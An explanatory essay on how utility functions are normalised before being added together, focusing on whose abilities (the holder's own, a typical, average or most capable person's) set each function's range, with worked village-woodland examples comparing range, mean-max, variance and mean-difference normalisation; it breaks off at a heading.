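# Whose abilities set the scale: the reference population in normalising utility functions

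## Why utility functions need a common scale

Many questions in ethics and public policy involve adding up how much different people want things. Suppose a town can pay for a park or a library, but not both, and some residents would gain more from the park and others from the library. A utilitarian would choose the option that gives the larger sum of everyone's well-being. Economists represent what each resident wants with a utility function, which assigns every outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the resident prefers. But these numbers have no common unit, so adding one resident's 3 to another's 2 is like adding two lengths without knowing which is in feet and which is in metres.

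A utility function does not come with a fixed zero or unit, so several functions can go into one sum only after a normalisation, a rule that picks one zero and one unit for each. Many such rules measure how far a person could raise or lower each function and divide by that distance. People differ in what they can bring about, so the result depends on whose abilities are used: those of the person whose values are at stake, those of an average or typical person, or those of the most capable person around. Changing this reference person can reverse a decision.

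### What the numbers mean

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 how to measure preferences with gambles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates their method with three holidays. A traveller likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. This ranking leaves open whether Bangkok is nearly as good as Cardiff or barely better than Amsterdam. To find out, offer her a gamble that gives Cardiff with some probability and Amsterdam otherwise, and adjust the probability until she is indifferent between the gamble and a certain trip to Bangkok. If that happens at 3/4, Bangkok sits three quarters of the way up from Amsterdam to Cardiff. Put Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, and Bangkok gets

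1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1 = 3/4.

This sum of each prize's utility multiplied by its probability is the gamble's expected utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that if a person's preferences over gambles obey a few axioms, there is a utility function for which she prefers one gamble to another exactly when its expected utility is higher. The axioms require that she can compare any two gambles, that her preferences never run in a circle, that mixing the same third prospect equally into two gambles does not change which she prefers, and that no outcome is so good or so bad that it decides her preference however small its probability.

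The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary, though. If we put Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5, Bangkok is at 4, which is again three quarters of the way up. Each number on the new scale is four times the old one plus one, and both scales rank every gamble identically. In general, if u represents someone's preferences, so does a × u + b for any positive a and any b. Celsius and Fahrenheit likewise differ only in where zero is and how big a degree is.

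A second traveller could have exactly the same preferences, including the same 3/4. The three holidays might range from living hell to a dream come true for the first traveller, and from bad to slightly less bad for the second. The same utility function would describe both, and asking them about more gambles would not reveal the difference. The function shows how each person's preferences compare with one another, but not how they compare with anyone else's.

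We can compare people's levels of well-being or differences in their well-being. Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Aggregating extended preferences*, give an example of each. Queen Victoria was better off than an average Roman slave, which compares levels. The gap between them was also larger than the amount an extra scoop of ice cream adds to a child's well-being, which compares differences. The economist John Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, pointed out that a utilitarian sum requires comparable differences but not comparable levels.

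Suppose the town has two residents, Ann and Bob. Ann's utility function assigns 3 to the park and 0 to the library, and Bob's assigns 0 to the park and 2 to the library.

| Numbers in the sum | Park | Library | Larger total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann + Bob | 3 + 0 = 3 | 0 + 2 = 2 | Park |
| Ann + (2 × Bob) | 3 + 0 = 3 | 0 + 4 = 4 | Library |
| Ann + (Bob + 100) | 3 + 100 = 103 | 0 + 102 = 102 | Park |

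Moving Bob's zero adds 100 to both totals, so the ranking of the options stays the same. Doubling his numbers, which is the same as measuring him in a unit half the size, gives his preferred option the higher total. Yet his preferences haven't changed, and the doubled function describes them as accurately as the original.

### Harsanyi's weighted sum

One might hope that some reasonable conditions on social choice would fix the units. The most famous attempt to justify adding utilities goes a long way and then stops just short of this. Harsanyi made it in 1955, in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. He assumed that each person's preferences over gambles satisfy the axioms of expected utility, and that the preferences of society, or of an observer who judges on its behalf, satisfy them too. A third condition, named after the economist Vilfredo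 Pareto, ties the two together. In its strong form, if everyone finds one gamble at least as good as another, so does society, and if someone also strictly prefers it, society strictly prefers it. From these conditions it follows that social utility is a weighted sum of individual utilities:

social utility = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ + a constant,

where each weight w is a positive number.

In *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025) use an example with fruit to derive social utility as a sum of personal utilities. Ann and Bob both like bananas most and coconuts least, so each has a personal scale with coconut at 0 and banana at 1. Ann puts an apple at *a* on her scale, and Bob puts a strawberry at *s* on his. On the social scale, coconuts for both is 0 and bananas for both is 1. Let *w* be the social value of a banana for Ann and a coconut for Bob, and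 let *v* be the social value of the reverse. Ann is indifferent between an apple and a gamble that gives her a banana with probability *a* and otherwise a coconut, so if Bob gets a coconut either way, giving Ann an apple is socially worth *a* × *w*. By the same reasoning, a strawberry for Bob and a coconut for Ann is worth *s* × *v*.

Then toss a coin in two different ways:

- Heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry, and tails gives them both coconuts.
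- Heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a coconut, and tails gives Ann a coconut and Bob a strawberry.

Ann has a one-half chance of an apple under both arrangements, and Bob has a one-half chance of a strawberry under both. Neither of them minds which arrangement applies, so by the Pareto condition the arrangements are equally good for society. If x is the social value of Ann getting an apple and Bob getting a strawberry, then ½x = ½(a × w) + ½(s × v), so x = (a × w) + (s × v).

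The argument does not determine w and v. If we replace the apple and the strawberry with bananas, it follows that w + v = 1, but weights of 0.5 and 0.5 satisfy every condition, and so do weights of 0.99 and 0.01. An observer who already had complete social preferences could work out the weights from them, but the argument doesn't help someone who is still trying to decide what society should prefer.

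Demanding equal weights does not help either, because the demand is empty until someone has fixed the units of the utility functions. Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, note that the weights depend on which of the many equivalent utility functions represents each person. If Bob's function is doubled, his weight halves. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out that, since units are arbitrary, one can always build the weights into the functions and write the result as an unweighted sum.

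Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, accepts that Harsanyi established at most a weighted utilitarianism. She does defend him against the economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark, who objected that utilities derived from gambles need not measure well-being, even within a single life. Their objection concerns the shape of each person's scale, so resolving it either way would not settle the weights.

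Harsanyi thought that people could make the missing comparisons themselves. Someone with a spare concert ticket, for example, can usually decide which friend would enjoy it most. He modelled such judgements with a single function that takes a person's situation and psychological traits and returns that person's utility. He conceded that nobody knows this function well and that mistakes are likely, especially about people from very different cultures. When such comparisons are available, they determine the weights. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk show that if it makes no moral difference who has which level of well-being, everyone must get the same utility function of well-being. Normalisation is for people who lack these comparisons, do not trust them, or have a reason not to use them.

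### Range normalisation

The simplest normalisation gives every function the same top and the same bottom. Take a set of outcomes, find the highest and lowest values that u reaches on it, and replace u with

(u(x) − lowest u) / (highest u − lowest u).

The best outcome now scores 1, the worst scores 0, and everything else falls in between. This is called range normalisation because the denominator is the range, though many authors call it the zero-one rule. It removes the arbitrariness of the original scale, because the subtractions remove any constant added to u and the division cancels any multiplier. On the traveller's second scale, where the holidays had utilities 1, 4 and 5, Bangkok becomes (4 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 3/4, the same as on the first. The formula fails only for someone indifferent between all the outcomes, whose range is zero, but that person's function could not affect the choice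 anyway.

Karni and Weymark give the normalised numbers a concrete meaning. If one option scores 0.7 for someone and another scores 0.5, moving from the second to the first is worth as much to that person as a 20-percentage-point increase in the probability of getting their best outcome instead of their worst. Adding these scores across people gives the rule called relative utilitarianism. Karni and Weymark acknowledge that the rule rests on a moral judgement, which is to treat people as if they all had the same capacity for well-being, even if they do not.

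Range is only one possible yardstick. Other normalisations equalise the variance of each function, or the gap between its best and its average value.

### Three tasks with the same mathematics

Combining the preferences of several people is the oldest use of normalisation. The same arithmetic turns up in two other places.

A single person may value both a career and time with children, and a government may want both economic development and an undamaged environment. *A fungibility theorem* presents a result related to Harsanyi's, according to which a person with several values should maximise the expectation of a linear combination of them. A linear combination is a weighted sum, so the values need a common scale, just as different people's utility functions do.

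A common scale also matters when someone is unsure which moral theory is true. They can treat each theory as a function that scores options by how strong the reasons for choosing them are. One popular proposal is to multiply each theory's score for an option by the person's degree of belief in the theory, add the products, and pick the option with the highest total. But the theories have no shared unit. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* works through the case of total utilitarianism, which ranks populations by total well-being, and average utilitarianism, which ranks them by well-being per head. Quadrupling a population while halving its average well-being doubles the total, so the change is better under the first theory and worse under the second. Without a shared unit, we can't say whether the gain under the first is larger than the loss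 under the second.

Whether total or average utilitarianism dominates a decision depends on the population size at which their scales are set equal. Raising the average by one unit in a world of n people raises the total by n units. If this improvement counts equally under both theories in a world of one person, then in a world of eight billion it counts eight billion times as much under total utilitarianism, which will determine almost every decision even if the decision-maker thinks it is probably false. If the scales are instead set equal at a population of 10¹⁰⁰, average utilitarianism will determine almost every decision. In both cases, the decision-maker's degrees of belief in the two theories have hardly any influence.

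The three tasks differ in who holds the utility functions. Ann and Bob each have their own function and their own power to affect the world, while a person torn between two values, or between two theories, holds all of the functions at once. Fairness may also not carry over from people to values or theories, since it is much less clear that one can be unfair to average utilitarianism than to Bob.

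### What a normalisation is for

People who normalise can also be trying to do quite different things, and *Statistical normalization methods* distinguishes three aims.

The most ambitious purpose of a common scale is to report how people's strengths of preference actually compare. On this reading, range normalisation implies that Ann's best outcome is in fact as far above her worst as Bob's is above his. It is hard to see why that should be true of everyone, and a single person who plainly cares more than others about everything would refute it.

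A second aim is fairness, regardless of how people's utilities truly compare. Philosophers discuss the "utility monster", a being whose preferences are so intense that a utilitarian would have to give it everything. Someone who found this intolerable could accept that the monster's range of utility really is enormous and still shrink it to the standard size. Karni and Weymark's defence is roughly of this kind, since they grant that capacities for well-being may differ but equalise them on ethical grounds.

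The last aim is to supply a scale where no true comparison exists. Range voting, in which every voter scores the candidates between the same two limits, makes sense given this aim. The limits don't have to correspond to anything voters think or feel, as long as voters can accept them as rules for making a joint decision.

The objections a normalisation faces depend on which of these aims it serves. If range normalisation is meant to report how strongly people feel, evidence that Bob feels everything twice as strongly as Ann would refute it. The same evidence is a much weaker objection to range normalisation as a fair procedure, and there could be no such evidence if there is no fact about who feels more strongly.

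All three aims still require somebody to choose the best and worst outcomes used in the formula. In the town example, if only the park and the public library count, Ann's range is 3 and Bob's is 2, so her park and his library both score 1 and the rule returns a tie. But suppose Bob is rich enough to build a private library worth 8 on his scale. If that outcome counts, his range is 8, the public library scores 2/8 = 0.25, and the park wins. If instead Ann is the rich one and could buy an estate worth 12 on her scale, counting it makes her range 12, so the park scores 3/12 = 0.25 and the public library wins. Counting either the private library or the estate therefore decides the vote, even though neither is on the town's agenda.

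A range is always a range over the outcomes that somebody could bring about. Whose outcomes should they be?

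## The person themselves, an average person, a typical person or the most capable

The question of whose abilities should set the scale came up in January 2019, in an online discussion of how to combine one person's conflicting values into a single utility function. The proposal was to range-normalise each value, using the best and worst policies the person could follow for it. A policy is a complete plan of what the person would do in every situation they might meet.

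One reader asked whether the best policy meant the best that a human being could realistically manage or the best that an agent without practical limits could manage. The author thought that either would work. The reader replied that the two lead to very different weights, and that "realistic" was unclear because it could mean realistic for the person whose values are at stake, for a typical human, or for the most capable human alive.

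### Realistic and unlimited policies

One of the two values the reader compared was total hedonistic utilitarianism, on which each extra unit of pleasure counts as much as the last, however much there is already. Someone who took over the universe could fill it with pleasure or, under the worst policy, with suffering. If the same person controlled only one eight-billionth of the universe, roughly an equal share for everyone alive, they could still fill their share with either, but the gap between best and worst would be one eight-billionth as large. Going from the realistic policy to the unlimited one therefore multiplies the range of this value by 8 billion.

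The other value had strongly diminishing returns, so the first resources did most of the good. Someone who mainly wants their own town to flourish would have a value like this, since an extra galaxy would hardly help the town. The reader guessed that taking over the universe might multiply the range of such a value by only 2, or perhaps by 100.

If the linear value's range grows 8 billion times and the other's only doubles, the linear value's weight relative to the other falls by a factor of

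8 billion / 2 = 4 billion.

If the diminishing value's range grows a hundredfold instead, the factor is 8 billion / 100 = 80 million.

Suppose the person finds the two values equally convincing and sets their ranges equal at the realistic scale. In ordinary life, each value then has one normalised unit at stake. If the person gained control of the universe, the linear value would have 8 billion units at stake and the other would have 2, so the linear value would determine every decision. But if the person sets the ranges equal at the unlimited scale, the linear value has one eight-billionth of a unit at stake in ordinary life, while the other has half a unit. The other value would then determine almost every decision the person will ever face. The choice of reference therefore sets how much power a person must have for the two values to have equal amounts at stake.

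The proposer conceded the point and settled on the best and worst that the people "themselves could do". On this view, the range shows how much a value would gain if its holder switched from working against it to working for it, and the full effect of that switch should count. The proposer noted that this effect is huge if the person is about to program an AI, so realistic abilities need not be small. The reader still found it strange that two otherwise identical people should end up with different values because one is more capable.

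### Definitions

Let r be the reference person, whose available policies supply the outcomes. Write E[u | π] for the expected value of u if r follows policy π and everybody else does what they would have done anyway. The range of u for r is

R_r(u) = (highest E[u | π]) − (lowest E[u | π]),

where π runs over all the policies open to r. These policies and their results make up r's capability. (The economist Amartya Sen's "capability approach" uses the word in a different sense.)

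Normalising u means multiplying it by 1/R_r(u), and likewise for v, so the weight of u relative to v is

(1/R_r(u)) / (1/R_r(v)) = R_r(v)/R_r(u).

A relative weight of 0.5 means that gaining one unit of u exactly makes up for losing half a unit of v. The figure has little meaning alone because it depends on the units in which we first wrote u and v. We can still meaningfully compare the figures for two different reference people, because the original units cancel out.

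The range uses expected values, so a remote possibility counts only in proportion to its probability. Suppose someone holds a lottery ticket with a one-in-ten-million chance of winning £10 million. For a utility function that is linear in money, using the ticket rather than tearing it up adds only £1 to the range. In the comments on *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a post about work with Owen Cotton-Barratt, Toby Ord and Will MacAskill on combining moral theories, one reader complained that range normalisation lets wildly counterfactual situations determine what we do. The reply was that the rule is "a bit less stupid" because it uses expected utility given a policy, not the highest utility that could possibly occur.

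There are four main candidates for the reference. One is own reference, which measures each utility function by what its holder could achieve. If Ann holds u and Bob holds v, the relative weight of u is R_Bob(v)/R_Ann(u), so the numerator depends on Bob's abilities and the denominator on Ann's. If one person holds both functions, as in the 2019 discussion, the numerator and denominator both depend on that person's abilities.

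The other three are common references, which measure every function by the same abilities. Those abilities come from a reference population, such as a town or everyone alive. An average person has the population's mean capability, a typical person its median, and the most capable person its highest.

*Intertheoretic utility comparison* takes the agent's own policies as the natural choice, because the agent actually controls them. It also mentions that the full version of the work allowed a larger "normalisation set". A common reference needs something like this, since the options used to set the scale may include things the decision-maker could never do.

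The reference determines which functions have a range of zero and so drop out, and functions with a range just above zero get very large multipliers. Suppose Ann wants a distant glacier to survive, and her function is 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. With Ann as the reference, her function drops out if nothing she does affects the glacier's survival. If she can change the probability of survival by one billionth, her range is one billionth and her function is multiplied by a billion. This is harmless while Ann alone acts on the sum, since she can change the normalised function by at most one unit. But a president who acts on the same sum and can change the probability by one tenth can change the normalised function by 100 million units. With the president as the reference, the multiplier would be only 10.

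Means and medians also require capability to be a number, such as an income or a quantity of some good, but people's abilities often can't be measured on a single scale. A billionaire can do more for libraries than a great violinist can, and the violinist can do more for the performance of Bach. Nobody is the most capable for both purposes. We could still take the highest range for each function separately, but the result would describe an imaginary person with the billionaire's money and the violinist's skill.

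### When the reference makes no difference

Replacing the reference person r with another person, s, leaves every relative weight unchanged exactly when it multiplies all the ranges by the same factor c, so that R_s(f) = c × R_r(f) for every function f in the sum.

If there is such a number, it cancels:

R_s(v)/R_s(u) = (c × R_r(v))/(c × R_r(u)) = R_r(v)/R_r(u).

For the converse, suppose the relative weight of u and v is the same for both reference people, so that

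R_s(v)/R_s(u) = R_r(v)/R_r(u).

Multiply both sides by R_s(u)/R_r(v), and we get

R_s(v)/R_r(v) = R_s(u)/R_r(u).

The left side is the factor by which the range of v grew, and the right side is the factor by which the range of u grew. If relative weights are the same for every pair of functions, every function's range must have grown by the same factor, c.

Sometimes the choice of reference person doesn't matter even when the utility functions really conflict. Suppose u rises by the same amount for every pound spent on parks, and v rises by the same amount for every pound spent on libraries. A reference person with £10 million has ten times the range of one with £1 million on both functions, so either person gives the same relative weights. The same is true if each function rises with the square root of the money spent on it, because both ranges then grow by a factor of √10. Diminishing returns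 change the relative weights only if they set in faster for one function than for the other.

The condition is much harder to meet if both functions depend on the quantity of a single good. Suppose a reference person can produce any amount from 0 up to some limit k, and both functions rise with the amount. If the relative weight is the same for every limit, then v(k) − v(0) must be the same multiple of u(k) − u(0) for every k. The choice of reference person is therefore sure to make no difference only if v is u on another scale, in which case the two functions rank every gamble over the good in the same way.

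### Ten people and one good

In a hypothetical village of ten people, nine can each plant up to 1 hectare of woodland, and one, who owns heavy machinery, can plant up to 91. Each can also choose to plant nothing. A conservationist has two values concerning woodland. On the first, every hectare matters equally, so planting k hectares scores u(k) = k. On the second, each hectare matters less than the one before, with v(k) = k/(k + 1). One hectare scores 0.5 on v, ten score 0.909, and no amount reaches 1.

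Suppose nine of ten villagers can plant 1 hectare each and the tenth can plant 91. The median capacity is 1 hectare. The mean is (9 × 1 + 91)/10 = 10 hectares, which is not the capacity of any villager. We can measure both utility functions by the abilities of an imaginary person who can plant 10 hectares, or we can calculate each function's range for each of the ten villagers and average those ranges.

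The conservationist now considers an option that adds 1 to u and reduces v. Accepting it raises the normalised sum if 1/R_r(u) is greater than the loss in v divided by R_r(v), or equivalently, if the relative weight of u is greater than that loss.

| Reference | Range of u | Range of v | Relative weight of u | Accept a loss of 0.2 in v? | Accept a loss of 0.07 in v? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical person | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Yes | Yes |
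| Person of mean capability | 10 | 0.909 | 0.091 | No | Yes |
| Ranges averaged over all ten | 10 | 0.549 | 0.055 | No | No |
| Most capable person | 91 | 0.989 | 0.011 | No | No |

Gambles can produce options like these. Suppose the conservationist can swap one certain hectare for a one-in-three chance of six hectares. The expected number of hectares rises from 1 to 2, so the expected value of u rises by 1. The expected value of v falls from 0.5 to 1/3 × 6/7 = 0.286, a loss of about 0.21. The conservationist should take the gamble if the reference is a typical villager and refuse it if the reference is an average villager. A safer gamble, with a 55% chance of 3.65 hectares, lowers the expected value of v by only about 0.07, and here the two kinds of average give different answers.

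Using the person's own abilities as the reference doesn't give one fixed row for the table, because the weight depends on who the conservationist is. One of the nine would use a weight of 0.5 and the machine owner would use 0.011, even if both held the same two values with equal conviction.

The same functions reproduce the lower of the two guesses about taking over the universe. Let one unit be an ordinary person's share of the universe, so that the whole is 8 billion units. The range of u then grows from 1 to 8 billion, while the range of v almost exactly doubles, from 0.5 to just under 1. If there were no limit to what the reference person could produce, the range of u would grow indefinitely while that of v stayed below 1, and the relative weight of u would shrink towards zero.

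The typical person and the average person also respond very differently to changes in the population. If the machine owner buys better equipment and can plant 991 hectares, both average weights fall about tenfold, while the typical weight stays at 0.5. One neighbour's purchase has changed how an "average" villager's abilities weight the conservationist's two values. The median avoids this, but it can stay the same when a large minority become more capable, then jump when a few more people do. The typical weight would still be 0.5 if four villagers could each plant 91 hectares, but it would be 0.011 if six could.

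We also have to decide who belongs to the population. If the machine owner lives outside the village boundary and we count only the nine others, the typical, average and most capable villagers all have the same abilities, and every method gives 0.5.

A more capable reference can also increase the weight of a linear function. In this example, the worst anyone can do is plant nothing. Suppose people can also destroy woodland, and replace v with w(k) = 1 − 2^(−k), which rises ever more slowly as woodland is added and falls ever more steeply as it is lost. Someone who can add or remove 1 hectare has a range of 2 on u and 1.5 on w, so the relative weight of u is 0.75. Someone who can add or remove 10 hectares has a range of 20 on u and about 1,024 on w, so the relative weight of u rises to about 51. Almost all of the increase in w's range comes from the extra power to destroy.

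### Why the averages disagree

Both kinds of average give u the same range, 10, because u is linear, so we can average either the hectares or their values. On v, the two averages differ. A single person who can plant 10 hectares has a range of 0.909, but the mean of the ten villagers' ranges is 0.549, because nine of them have a range of only 0.5 and the machine owner's extra 90 hectares add just 0.489 to that. Averaging the hectares first gives a higher figure because it in effect takes most of the machine owner's ability and spreads it among people for whom it counts for much more on v.

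The function v is concave, meaning its graph bends downwards as k increases. By Jensen's inequality, the average value of a concave function is never higher than its value at the average. So averaging the ranges gives v a smaller divisor than using the range of a person of mean capability. This gives v more weight, and u's relative weight falls from 0.091 to 0.055. For a convex function, whose graph bends upwards, averaging the ranges would give the larger divisor.

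The median doesn't have this problem. Both functions rise with k, so ranking the villagers by either one gives the same order as ranking them by hectares. We therefore get the same answer whether we find the median villager and then work out their range, or work out everyone's range and take the median. This is also true of the most capable person.

A third way to average is to use each villager in turn as the reference, normalise both functions each time, and take the mean of the ten results. This averages the weights, 1/R, instead of the ranges. The mean weight of u is (9 × 1 + 1/91)/10 = 0.901, and that of v is (9 × 2 + 92/91)/10 = 1.901, so the relative weight of u is 0.47. That is close to the typical villager's 0.5, because the machine owner's large ranges give small weights, which hardly affect the mean. Someone who asks for "the average person" as the reference could therefore get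 0.47, 0.091 or 0.055, and would accept the one-in-three gamble only with the first figure.

### When nobody knows what the reference person could do

Capability depends on the world as well as the person. Someone who controls the whole universe can create far more pleasure if the universe is large than if it is small, and we don't know how large it is.

Wei Dai (2014) discussed a related problem in *Is the potential astronomical waste in our universe too small to care about?*, using the "Moral Parliament", a model by Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord in which delegates for moral theories bargain over what to do. If nobody knows how much computation the universe can support, delegates can trade votes in one possible universe for votes in another. Dai suggested that the result could be surprisingly little concern for the vast value lost when the universe's resources go unused.

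In September 2019, Dai raised the problem for normalisation in the comments on *Best utility normalisation method to date?*. The post proposes dividing each utility function by the gap between what its best policy achieves and what following one of the functions at random achieves. Someone who normalises while unsure of the universe's size will put almost all of their effort into total utilitarianism if the universe turns out larger than expected, and almost none if it turns out smaller.

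Range normalisation has the same difficulty. Use u and v again, and suppose there is a 99% chance that the universe has room for 10 units of the good and a 1% chance that it has room for a million. The reference person could produce all of it or none. The expected range of u is then about 10,010, nearly all of it from the unlikely large universe, and the expected range of v is about 0.91. This is what remains at stake once the size is known:

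| Actual room in the universe | Normalised units at stake for u | Normalised units at stake for v |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.001 | 1.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 1.1 |

The linear function has almost no influence on the decision if the universe is small, but nearly determines it if the universe is large. Before anyone knew the size, the two functions had equal expected stakes, but those stakes were distributed differently across the possible sizes.

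The post's author suggested normalising separately for each possible size of the universe, so that both functions would have one unit at stake whatever the size turned out to be. The author pointed out that total utilitarianism then gets less weight in large universes and more in small ones, and that the expected value of the separately normalised function no longer matches that of the original. In the example, producing one unit of the good would score 1/10 in the small universe and one millionth in the large one, although it is worth the same in both on u. The separately normalised function therefore ranks gambles differently from u.

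### Supplying outcomes and supplying a standard of feeling

In the woodland example, we use only the villagers' abilities, not their preferences. A typical villager could hate woodland and still serve as the reference, because we need to know only that they could plant anything from 0 to 1 hectare. The conservationist's functions then assign values to those amounts.

A typical person could also set the standard for strength of feeling, without reference to anyone's abilities. We might define one unit of utility as the strength of a typical person's wish to avoid a day of toothache, then give Bob's function a larger multiplier if he feels things more strongly than a typical person does. *Combining individual preference utility functions* considers a similar approach, weighting each person's function by an individual measure of intensity before adding the functions together. One worry it raises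 is that many preferences concern other people's behaviour or experiences, such as a wish to promote a religion.

We can tell which role a reference person plays by changing one thing about them at a time. Suppose the nine ordinary villagers come to care passionately about trees but can't plant any more than before. The weights in the table stay the same, but a standard based on how strongly a typical villager feels about woodland would change. Now suppose their feelings stay the same but each of them gets a machine that can plant 10 hectares. The typical villager's relative weight for u drops from 0.5 to 0.091, while the standard based on feeling does not change.

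If a reference person's feelings set the scale, we need the comparisons between people that range normalisation tries to avoid. *Extended preferences and interpersonal comparisons* examines what fact about well-being could make such comparisons true. We don't need such a fact if the reference person supplies only outcomes. We then need to know what that person could bring about, which is hard, but not what it is like to be them.

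The two jobs are easy to confuse when a value concerns its holder's own life. Suppose Ann wants to play the piano well, and we measure this wish by what a typical person could achieve. A stranger with typical abilities could pay for her lessons but couldn't practise for her, so the range of possible outcomes would be small. If Ann herself had typical abilities, she could practise every day, and the range would be much larger. The second reading seems closer to what people mean when they ask what a typical person could do. It replaces Ann's abilities but keeps her preferences. If we also gave her a typical person's liking for the piano, we would no longer be measuring her wish. The two readings usually give the same answer for values like the conservationist's, which do not concern the holder's own life.

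One could also avoid reference outcomes by giving people concrete examples and seeing how strongly they approve or disapprove. The January 2019 proposal suggests that this might be a more natural way to normalise, but notes the drawback of scope insensitivity: people's feelings respond only weakly to the number of lives or the amount of good involved. Someone who believes that a million deaths are a thousand times worse than a thousand deaths may feel about equally horrified by both. Measured by feeling, that person's value would seem to have sharply diminishing returns. Using reference outcomes preserves the thousandfold difference, but the size of those outcomes then depends on whose abilities we use.

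## How the measure of spread changes the effect

The range of a utility function depends only on its best and worst outcomes. If the outcomes come from a whole population, one unusually capable member can set the scale for everyone. Other measures of spread also depend on how common each outcome is, and some greatly reduce that member's influence.

### A set of outcomes or a distribution

We can pool every outcome that at least one member of a population could bring about. In the village of ten, the pooled set runs from no woodland to the 91 hectares that the machine owner can plant. The machine owner, who is the most capable villager, could bring about every outcome in that set alone, so the weight of u(k) = k relative to v(k) = k/(k + 1) is 0.011 whether we use everyone's outcomes or only the machine owner's.

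When abilities differ in kind, the set's range can be wider than any one member's. Suppose one villager can plant 5 hectares but fell nothing, while another can fell 5 hectares but plant nothing. Each has a range of 5 on u, but the set has a range of 10.

Adding outcomes can widen a function's range but never narrow it, so whoever chooses the set can weaken a function by adding outcomes on which it takes extreme values. A commenter on *Intertheoretic utility comparison simple theory*, a post that lists axioms a normalisation might satisfy, objected that nobody should be able to shift the result towards one moral theory by adding impossible outcomes that are nearly neutral on that theory but very good or very bad on its rival. The commenter also gave a counter-argument, that someone who doesn't yet know which outcomes are impossible may want weights that stay the same when they find out.

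We can instead use a population to define a probability distribution, by drawing a member at random and then drawing one of the things they could do. Suppose each villager is equally likely to plant nothing and to plant as much as they can. These probabilities weight the villagers' options and don't predict what they will do. Planting nothing then has a probability of 0.5. Nine of the ten villagers can plant at most 1 hectare, so planting 1 hectare has a probability of 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. The tenth can plant 91, so planting 91 hectares has a probability of 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05.

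### Mean-max, variance and mean difference

Range normalisation ignores these probabilities, but three other normalisations use them:

- Mean-max normalisation divides a function by the gap between its highest value and its average value. The average is what someone could expect from picking an option at random.
- Variance normalisation gives every function the same variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean. In practice we divide by the standard deviation, the square root of the variance.
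- Mean-difference normalisation divides by the average gap between two options drawn independently.

*Intertheoretic utility comparison* favours mean-max on intuitive grounds. The job of an agent with a single utility function is to move the outcome from random to best, and the mean-max gap measures the value of doing so. The worst outcome plays no part in that job, and the post suggests that a scale which depends on it might invite extortion.

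In the village, u has an average of 0.45 × 1 + 0.05 × 91 = 5 and a maximum of 91, so its mean-max gap is 86. The average of v is 0.274 and its maximum is 0.989, a gap of 0.715. The weight of u relative to v is therefore 0.715/86 = 0.008. Using the standard deviations instead, 19.7 for u and 0.293 for v, gives a weight of 0.015. The table compares these figures with those for a village that has no machine owner and for a population of 500,000 that has only one, where the probability of planting 91 hectares is one in a million.

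| Measure | No machine owner | One in ten | One in 500,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range | 0.5 | 0.011 | 0.011 |
| Mean-max | 0.5 | 0.008 | 0.008 |
| Variance | 0.5 | 0.015 | 0.49 |
| Mean difference | 0.5 | 0.033 | 0.50 |

Without the machine owner, the only outcomes are 0 and 1 hectare. v is half of u on both, so every measure of spread gives 0.5.

Range and mean-max both depend on the highest value, so the most capable person keeps almost the same influence however rare such people are. Under variance, the machine owner's influence shrinks with their share of the population. If one person in a million owns a machine, the outcome of 91 hectares adds about 91²/1,000,000 = 0.008 to a variance of 0.25.

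Variance can still be sensitive to rare people if they are capable enough. Because it squares distances, someone who is a thousand times rarer has about the same effect if they are 32 times more capable. If the one machine owner in 500,000 could plant 91,000 hectares, the relative weight would fall from 0.49 to 0.003. With mean difference, which doesn't square distances, the weight would fall only to 0.37.

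### Formal properties

One test of a normalisation is whether it treats opposite preferences alike. Suppose a neighbour wants as little woodland as possible and has the function −u. Range, variance and mean difference give u and −u the same divisor, but mean-max does not. The neighbour's best outcome is 0 hectares, which scores 0, and the average is −5, so the gap is 5, compared with 86 for u. Each hectare therefore counts 17 times as much for the person who dislikes woodland as for the person who likes it. *Statistical normalization methods* rejects mean-max because of cases like this. It also rejects the gap between the average and the worst option, which Amartya Sen's work suggests and which has the opposite bias.

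We can also test the measures by adding duplicates, options that have the same value as an existing one on every function. Suppose we list three options, planting 0, 1 or 91 hectares, and count them equally. Under variance, the relative weight of u is 0.009. Suppose we then distinguish options by details that affect neither function, such as the day of the week and the colour of the spade, and end up with 500,000 ways to plant nothing, 499,999 ways to plant 1 hectare and one way to plant 91. If we count all million options equally, the relative weight rises to 0.49. The range gives 0.011 for both lists because duplicates can't change the highest or lowest value, but they can change the other three measures.

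The third test concerns irrelevant information. Suppose there is a 50% chance of a wet year, in which only u is at stake, and a 50% chance of a dry year, in which only v is. A policy specifies what to do in each. If the options in the two years are equally spread out, the functions have equal standard deviations. Now suppose that in a wet year the decision-maker will also see whether a distant star looks red or blue, which are equally likely. Neither function depends on the star, but a policy can now specify one action for a red star and another for a blue one. If we draw those actions independently, good and bad choices partly cancel out, so the standard deviation of u falls by a factor of √2 and its weight rises by about 41%.

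Range and mean-max pass this test because, whatever the colour, the best policy chooses the best action, the worst policy chooses the worst, and the average is unaffected. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* treats the failure of variance and mean difference as a serious problem, since we then can't set aside irrelevant facts before we normalise.

| Measure | Same divisor for u and −u | Unaffected by duplicates | Unaffected by irrelevant information |
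|---|---|---|---|
| Range | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mean-max | No | No | Yes |
| Variance | Yes | No | No |
| Mean difference | Yes | No | No |

Range normalisation is the crudest of the four and the only one to pass all three tests. It takes no account of how many options or people there are at each level, which is why it ignores duplicates but also why it is so sensitive to the machine owner.

### The random-dictator policy

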